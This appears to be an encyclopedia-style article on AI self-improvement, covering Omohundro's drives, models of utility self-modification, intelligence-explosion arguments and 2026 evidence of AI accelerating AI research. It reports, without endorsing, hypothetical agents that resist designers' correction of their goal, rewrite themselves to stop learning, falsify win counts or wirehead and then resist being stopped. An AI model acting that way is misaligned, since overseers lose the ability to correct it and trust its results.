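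Suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step and values a reward at nine-tenths of what the same reward would be worth one step earlier. Continuing to play is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose also that once it types the command, it stops playing sensibly and earns nothing after the current step.

| Type of agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
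| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent deliberately ruins its goal, because its new utility function will rate everything as perfect. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this, and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent might ruin its goal by accident, since it doesn't realise that the change will affect what it does. Only the realistic agent has Omohundro's drive to preserve its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing the best actions, it will only change into versions that also choose the best actions by its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had shown the weaker result that an optimal agent of this kind can leave itself unmodified.

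The proof covers only certain kinds of tampering. A realistic agent would not replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro had warned in Memphis about a machine whose goal is to raise an internal count of its wins, since such a machine could raise the count without playing. He recommended defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

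The model also assumes that the agent's changes to itself affect what it observes only through its actions. This excludes an exception that Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman. A system in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate, even at great harm to itself, and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. Adopting a different goal then serves the old one, because the opponent responds to the change itself.

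Perhaps the most important limitation is that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. For the realistic agent, e is always either 0 or 1. Everitt and colleagues said the next step for the theory was to include learning about the consequences of modifications. According to the 2026 survey of self-improvement in large models, how well goals survive when systems based on language models revise their own methods of improvement over many updates is still an open question. The survey adds that guarantees for one version of such a method need checking again when a new version starts selecting successors.

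An agent that protects its goal perfectly will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong goal. If they built it to learn its goal gradually from people, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve the present one.

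## From self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

A system that judges the risk worth taking may still improve itself only once, like the chess program that stops after one course of study. Many people who cite Omohundro, however, expect a machine to get better at improving itself each time it does so, and soon to far surpass humans. That idea predates his account of these drives by four decades and rests on a different argument.

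### Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again.

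Yampolskiy quotes two other pioneers with similar ideas. Marvin Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity would build ever poorer machines, while those above it could build machines more capable than themselves.

Good's argument concerns what an ultraintelligent machine could do. He did not suppose that it would want to design a successor, because its owners could ask it to. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" starts at a modest level and does have self-improvement as a purpose, but only because its designers deliberately gave it that purpose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with inventing it.

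Yudkowsky mentioned Good's passage at the Singularity Summit. In his own talk there, Omohundro said these were "very strong words" and that if they were even remotely true, the technology could change every aspect of human life. He then argued that even a program built only to play chess would have a motive to improve itself, without any designer deciding to give it one. If Good and Omohundro were both right, someone could set off an intelligence explosion without meaning to.

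The combined argument of Omohundro and Good has three parts: AI systems will want to improve themselves, they will be able to, and each improvement will make the next one easier. Omohundro argued for the first. The second follows from Good's definition of his machine as better than people at designing machines. In his widely quoted passage, Good gave no reason why the gains should continue.

An intelligence explosion does not require an AI that wants to improve itself. A company can use an AI to help design its next model, and if each model speeds up work on the one after it, progress will accelerate even if no system has Omohundro's drive. Conversely, a system may have the drive and the ability to improve itself, but each gain may be smaller than the last.

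Shrinking gains also weaken a system's motive to improve itself, as they did when the chess program skipped its second course of study. If the gains grew instead, the program would have reason to continue for as long as more ability helped it achieve its goal. A program that already wins every game has no use for more skill, though it might still have reason to play faster.

### Whether a machine can improve itself without limit

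By the time Omohundro gave his talk, researchers had spent half a century writing programs that were supposed to learn and grow without limit, such as Eurisko in the early 1980s, and all of them had stopped improving. Sceptics called the hope of building such a machine the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examined and rejected their case, although he accepted that the experiments so far supported them.

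Hall asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit. He noted that being able to build one's equal would not be enough, because people might one day create an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might create another, without either being able to build anything more intelligent.

Sceptics could point out that no known mind has this ability. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI, and individual humans do not improve themselves ever faster. Sceptics could also argue from learning theory that a system that learns quickly must start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and that those assumptions limit what it can learn.

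Hall answered by pointing to the scientific community. One scientist may get stuck in a mistaken way of looking at a problem, but a community tries many ways and eventually finds one that fits. Science as a whole has no apparent ceiling, so Hall argued that enough machines as able as human scientists should have none either.

This also led Hall to expect a slow start. He thought self-improvement would become self-reinforcing only once there was a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that turning even a complete theory of the mind into working software would take years. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers. That was wrong, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But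 current models of an intelligence explosion, like Hall's account, start from a large population of automated researchers.

Yampolskiy collected more technical objections. One closely fits Omohundro's picture of a self-improving compiler. A program that optimises other programs can optimise itself, and might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second. After a few more rounds it would stop improving, having gained about 24 per cent, because repeating the same method soon yields no further gains. To continue, the program would have to invent better optimisation methods.

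Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a program gains very little information by rewriting itself. The version after n rewrites contains at most about log n more bits than the original, because the original program and the number n are enough to reproduce it. After a million rewrites, that is about 20 bits. The proof applies only to a program that receives no new data, and it limits information rather than skill. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from little more than the rules by playing against itself, and it beat one of the strongest chess programs of its day.

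He also argues that the idea of self-improvement is contradictory. If a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve it all along. This argument seems to depend on the meaning of "can". A student who will be able to read Russian after five years of study cannot read it today, and the time such learning takes is what matters in an intelligence explosion.

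Yampolskiy's most intuitive worry is that a system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. But developers already improve neural networks whose weights they cannot interpret, which suggests that improvement does not require full understanding.

### How long each doubling takes

The claim that each improvement makes the next one easier can be stated mathematically. Researchers usually describe software by a single number, its level, S. One common measure is how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance, so that S doubles when the same result takes half the computing. Suppose that S grows as the accumulated research effort, R, raised to a power r:

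S ∝ R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Doubling the total research ever done doubles the software level if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and raises it by about 41 per cent if r is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the effort it supplies each month is proportional to S. Each time the software level doubles, the automated workforce doubles too. To double the level again, accumulated effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice the workforce does that work, and so each doubling takes

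2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Work per doubling, relative to the previous one | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings (months) | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 295 | Never completed |
| 1 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 | Never completed |
| 1.25 | 1.74 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 70 | Within about 93 months |

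When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which in this case is 12 / (1 − 0.871) ≈ 93 months. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. The model must therefore break down by month 93. When r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop, and the software still becomes about a thousand times better in 25 years.

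Even when r is 1.25, each doubling takes 74 per cent more work than the last, but it arrives sooner because the workforce grows faster than the work required. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction for technology in general, where progress can speed up even though each advance takes more work, if more people can work in parallel and share their results. An explosion therefore requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

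The calculation assumes a fixed stock of computing hardware and no other bottleneck. It also assumes that AI has taken over all the research, that r stays constant, and that doubling research effort at any moment doubles the rate of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a similar model, with fixed computing power and research labour proportional to the software level. Its results depend partly on how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, a factor the table leaves out.

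That first jump might be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) a day, and that a human researcher's daily work is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens. If AI were as good as an expert and no more expensive to run than now, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies currently employ thousands. How much those 20 million could do with the same laboratory is a separate question.

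### Arguments about returns

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea of an intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could quickly go from obscurity to overwhelming power, because an AI could rewrite the processes it thinks with. Hanson expected AI to improve as most technology does, through many contributors who each make small advances and borrow from one another. He thought no single system would contribute enough to its own progress to pull far ahead of the rest.

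Hanson had predicted that an economy with human-level machine workers would double in size every one to twelve months, so the disagreement was largely about where the gains would go. The returns model does not settle this, because r could be above 1 for AI research as a whole while many competitors accelerate together.

Two years later, the philosopher David Chalmers stated an assumption that Good had left implicit. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis holds and an AI can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 25th generation will be more than ten times as intelligent as the first AI. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before, no generation will be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. According to Yampolskiy,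 Chalmers also pointed out that the abilities people care about might not be correlated with the ability to design better software.

Chalmers's thesis does not specify how long each generation takes, which might be a week or a century. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the question as one of returns on investment, meaning how much extra thinking power an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He compared this to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, but said he was not arguing by analogy. The physicists tracked k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced. With k below 1 the reaction levelled off, and at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes.

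Yudkowsky described three scenarios. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests 1,000 units of thought gains about 6.9, and if it reinvests them all, its next gain is still about 6.9. In the "combustion", which he attributed to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In the "explosion", an AI has so many quick ways to improve itself that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

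Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains had apparently not become exponentially harder to find. People have also never been able to use the benefits of agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He admitted that his account of evolution was oversimplified. The evidence also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may be a poor guide to how hard it will be for engineers to improve software.

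The analogy with k can mislead because a chain reaction with k slightly above 1 has a constant doubling time. In the returns model, the doubling time is constant when r is exactly 1, but it gets shorter with each doubling when r is above 1.

More recently, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an explosion rely on implausible assumptions about growth. He says that good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks hold back the parts of a process that could go faster, and physical limits eventually stop growth. The first point has strong support. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has needed ever more research. But in those industries, better products, such as higher-yielding wheat, did not supply more researchers. Whether AI can increase the research effort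 faster than ideas become harder to find depends on the value of r.

### Estimates from AI research

Yudkowsky wanted each position stated precisely enough for history to contradict it, and researchers have since tried to measure r. If software and research effort have both grown at steady percentage rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms tripled each year, and that the numbers of researchers and experiment chips roughly tripled too. This gives an r of about 1, the threshold between progress slowing down and speeding up.

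Other estimates fall on both sides. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compared several published figures with his own. The last column of the table applies the formula above to each figure, again assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

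| Field of research | Central estimate of r | Range | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never completed |
| Language models, computing power to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Within 271 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Within 90 months |
| Language models, computing power to train them | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Within 43 months |

Only one of the four ranges lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli's own estimate, for running language models, shows that r can exceed 1 without a dramatic speedup. With r at 1.07, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 11.5, and the doublings would take more than 22 years to run away. Whether r is above 1 is therefore a separate question from whether years of progress could soon fit into months.

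Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They used Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's figures for three areas of AI research, where the central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as now. On the same assumptions, progress would become infinite about two months later.

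The result depends on Ho and Whitfill's unusual estimate that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6 on average. Tadepalli assumes instead that it can at most double the speed, since people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the speed and r stays at about 1.39, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

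Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the estimates. All the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software advances work well only on very large machines, so measured returns may be higher than they would be with fixed hardware. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. The usual measure of research effort, the number of people publishing papers in a field, could overstate or understate the actual effort.

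### Bottlenecks

In the returns model, research is a single activity that more AI workers can always speed up. But testing an idea in AI research usually requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that the conditions for an explosion depend heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If they cannot, fixed hardware limits research however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion is possible only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that a constant number of human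 researchers could have caused it unaided. Attempts to measure which case applies have been inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which nobody outside the companies can easily check.

Training time is a separate constraint, because a frontier training run can take three months or more. If r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the eleventh would take three months. Later doublings would have to happen faster than developers could train a new model in the usual way, although they might keep improving one model after its main training.

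Tadepalli objected to representing software with a single number, because this implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separated efficiency, the amount of research an AI does with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Improving only one of them is not enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

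An explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimated returns of 1.07 on efficiency. For capability, he used the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days, and the spread of task lengths in a set of 96 software and research tasks. He inferred that each doubling in length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If people did half the work now, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. This gives returns of 3.45 on capability.

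Tadepalli varied his assumptions in 200,000 simulations, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result reflects how widely the published data vary. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove nearly half the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

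Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of research than with others, which could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose a program spends 20 seconds on one routine and 10 on another, and an AI can speed up only the shorter one. The program may get faster quickly at first, but it will never take less than 20 seconds. There is already some evidence of such spurts. When tested on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

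An intelligence explosion can be more likely if hardware is allowed to grow. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and the extra chips make the next AI better. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops add to the effect of automated research, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Hardware growth would be slower than a change in software, since chip factories and data centres take years to build.

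They also roughly checked whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, using an index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. They calculated that, with r at 1, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, so research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or about 9 per cent a point.

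They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true return may be well below 9 per cent. But it has been rising, and AI companies already report that their research is speeding up. Chan and colleagues also think that the gains from newer systems are approaching the threshold. Two of the economists who made the calculation, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, called it "very loose". They wrote that shortages of data, chips and experiments might end an acceleration early, but concluded that the evidence for such shortages was too weak to rule out a long and rapid one.

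## Where gains in AI capability came from

Models of an intelligence explosion start from the recent pace of AI progress, which people set. Between 2007 and 2025, researchers chose nearly all the changes that made AI systems more capable. AI systems then began to do much of this work themselves, though mostly on tasks that people gave them.

### How people make a model

Developers first choose the neural network's design, including how many layers it has and how many numbers each layer passes on. They collect and filter text and buy or rent chips. Then they start a training program, which is separate from the network and adjusts its weights.

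In the main stage, pretraining, this program gives the network a passage of text and checks its prediction of each word fragment against the one that actually follows. The error is the loss:

L = −ln p

Here p is the probability the network gave to the correct fragment. The loss is 1.61 if p is 0.2, and 0.69 if p is 0.5. For each weight, the program works out how the loss would change if the weight were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

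new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. The learning rate, η, is a small number that engineers choose. If the loss rises at a rate of 0.5 and η is 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.0005. The program repeats this for billions of weights over an enormous amount of text.

Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model can compress the information in text, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A second training stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. The training program gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

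The model does not start or direct its own training. During pretraining it outputs only a set of probabilities, so it cannot change its data or learning rate, or end the run. During reinforcement learning its own attempts affect how it changes, but people choose the tasks and the scoring.

Omohundro's chess machine compared the 60 games it could win without changing itself with the 74 it could expect to win after tuning itself. At an AI company, engineers make this kind of comparison. They try a new method on small models, estimate how much it would help in a full-sized run, and decide whether the gain justifies the chips it would use.

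### More computing power or better methods

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power ("compute") or by finding methods that achieve more with the same amount. Researchers call the second kind of gain algorithmic progress and usually measure it, like the software level in the returns model, by how little compute is needed to reach a given ability. The two gains multiply, so a training run with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient matches a run with twelve times the compute and the old methods.

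In work published in 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). This was the standard estimate for some time.

Models have since improved so fast that individual tests soon become too easy to distinguish between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

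score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The number α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model 0.56 units above that scores about 75 per cent.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They found the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then used data on training compute to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the gain from methods at about sixfold a year, twice the older estimate.

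The share of progress that came from methods also depends on how fast compute grew. If developers quadrupled the compute of their largest runs each year, a threefold annual gain from methods would account for 44 per cent of the combined growth (ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4)), and a sixfold gain for 56 per cent. If compute only doubled each year, the sixfold gain would account for 72 per cent.

The MIRI analysis found a much larger gain of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. It counts improvements made after pretraining and tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Matching an ability that another model already has may be much easier than reaching a new one, so this figure probably overstates progress at the frontier.

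### What the better methods were

Some of the gains came from network design. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference, and the advantage grew with the size of the training run. In 2022, developers also corrected their rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text.

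Better data may have mattered more than better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and the newer text made it 12 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, with data accounting for two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

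The 2019 collection of training text held about nine billion word fragments from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were drawing on the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han's gain comes to about 1.9 times a year, far below sixfold. They measured only pretraining, in runs that were tiny by frontier standards. They suggested that small models benefit more than usual from well-chosen text, and that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

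Reinforcement learning brought large gains that pretraining loss does not show. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces figures for several OpenAI models from Kaplan's article. The last column gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI uses the statistical method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale.

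| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored lower than o1. At Anthropic, three successive Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

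The shift toward reinforcement learning also sped up progress as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, when developers were starting to rely more on it. AI agents were not yet doing much of the research, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving AI.

### Why compute still matters

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run.

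He also wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training text. Progress from better methods therefore also depends on compute, even if the final training run is modest.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that better methods come entirely from investment in compute. In their model, if compute grew more slowly, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow proportionally more slowly. This assumption rules out an explosion in AI capability driven by software alone.

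Some methods are also useful only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design called mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If a company adopts the design while enlarging its runs, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the design and the larger runs. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress often enough to keep this problem small, but he asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

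### AI begins to do the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has the most detailed public figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code on its own.

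A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic noted that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much more research would get done if the new code were as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and other work can partly substitute for code, they would do 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If only half of the code engineers now add is useful, useful code has grown fourfold, and the same formula gives a doubling.

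Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

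This is close to the skill Omohundro wanted to automate, which was rewriting a program to do the same job faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warned against treating it as a gain in real training. Comparing models is more informative because they all started from the same code. But Claude was not speeding up its own program, and Anthropic had set the task.

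In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of more open-ended research, in which teams of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 per cent and the strong one could reach 80, a method that got the strong model to 70 would have closed half the gap.

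Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings recovered 97 per cent. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made it easy for the agents to tell whether an idea had worked.

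Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with Claude and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

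Anthropic concluded that people are still better than Claude at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. It also found that human code review had become a new bottleneck, because Claude now writes code faster than its colleagues can review it.

### What staff surveys can show

Many claims about AI's contribution are based on surveys of its users. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain in productivity is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared working with Mythos Preview to working without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

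Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim that AI had quadrupled productivity at Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He wrote that AI would have to be as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, and he thought this very unlikely.

Anthropic used an earlier survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons were that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before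 automating all of it.

METR (2026) ran its own survey the same month. Respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The two figures can differ because people who can do a task quickly may do more tasks of little value. METR had doubts about the size of both increases.

### How much faster progress has become

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data, and interviewed about fifteen staff members.

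Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

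METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

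Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models make a one-off jump less likely. Earlier in the year, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had listed several explanations for such a jump, including that Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period or might have made one unusually large increase in training compute. He doubted then that AI was speeding up the research enough to explain the jump.

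### How much of the credit belongs to AI

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive if it has doubled the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Suppose that growth in compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must improve three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally for finding methods, and the number of experiment chips follows its old trend, researchers have to get nine (3²) times as much done. With somewhat different assumptions, Cotra's range is four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and she thought the figure might now be about ten.

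Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about chips. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. He used a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With unchanged chips, labour must become about 7.4 times as productive (3^(1/0.55)) for methods to improve three times as fast. If the company also triples its research compute, labour productivity only has to triple, and the extra chips account for 45 per cent of the acceleration. Taking this into account, Tadepalli put AI's share at less than half.

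METR's confidence about training compute does not address Tadepalli's point, which is about compute for experiments. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is indirectly responsible for some of the gains from those chips. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for predicting whether the acceleration would continue through a chip shortage.

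Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

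In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, 2026, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said observations of its current models were not the reason.

### Omohundro's picture and the record

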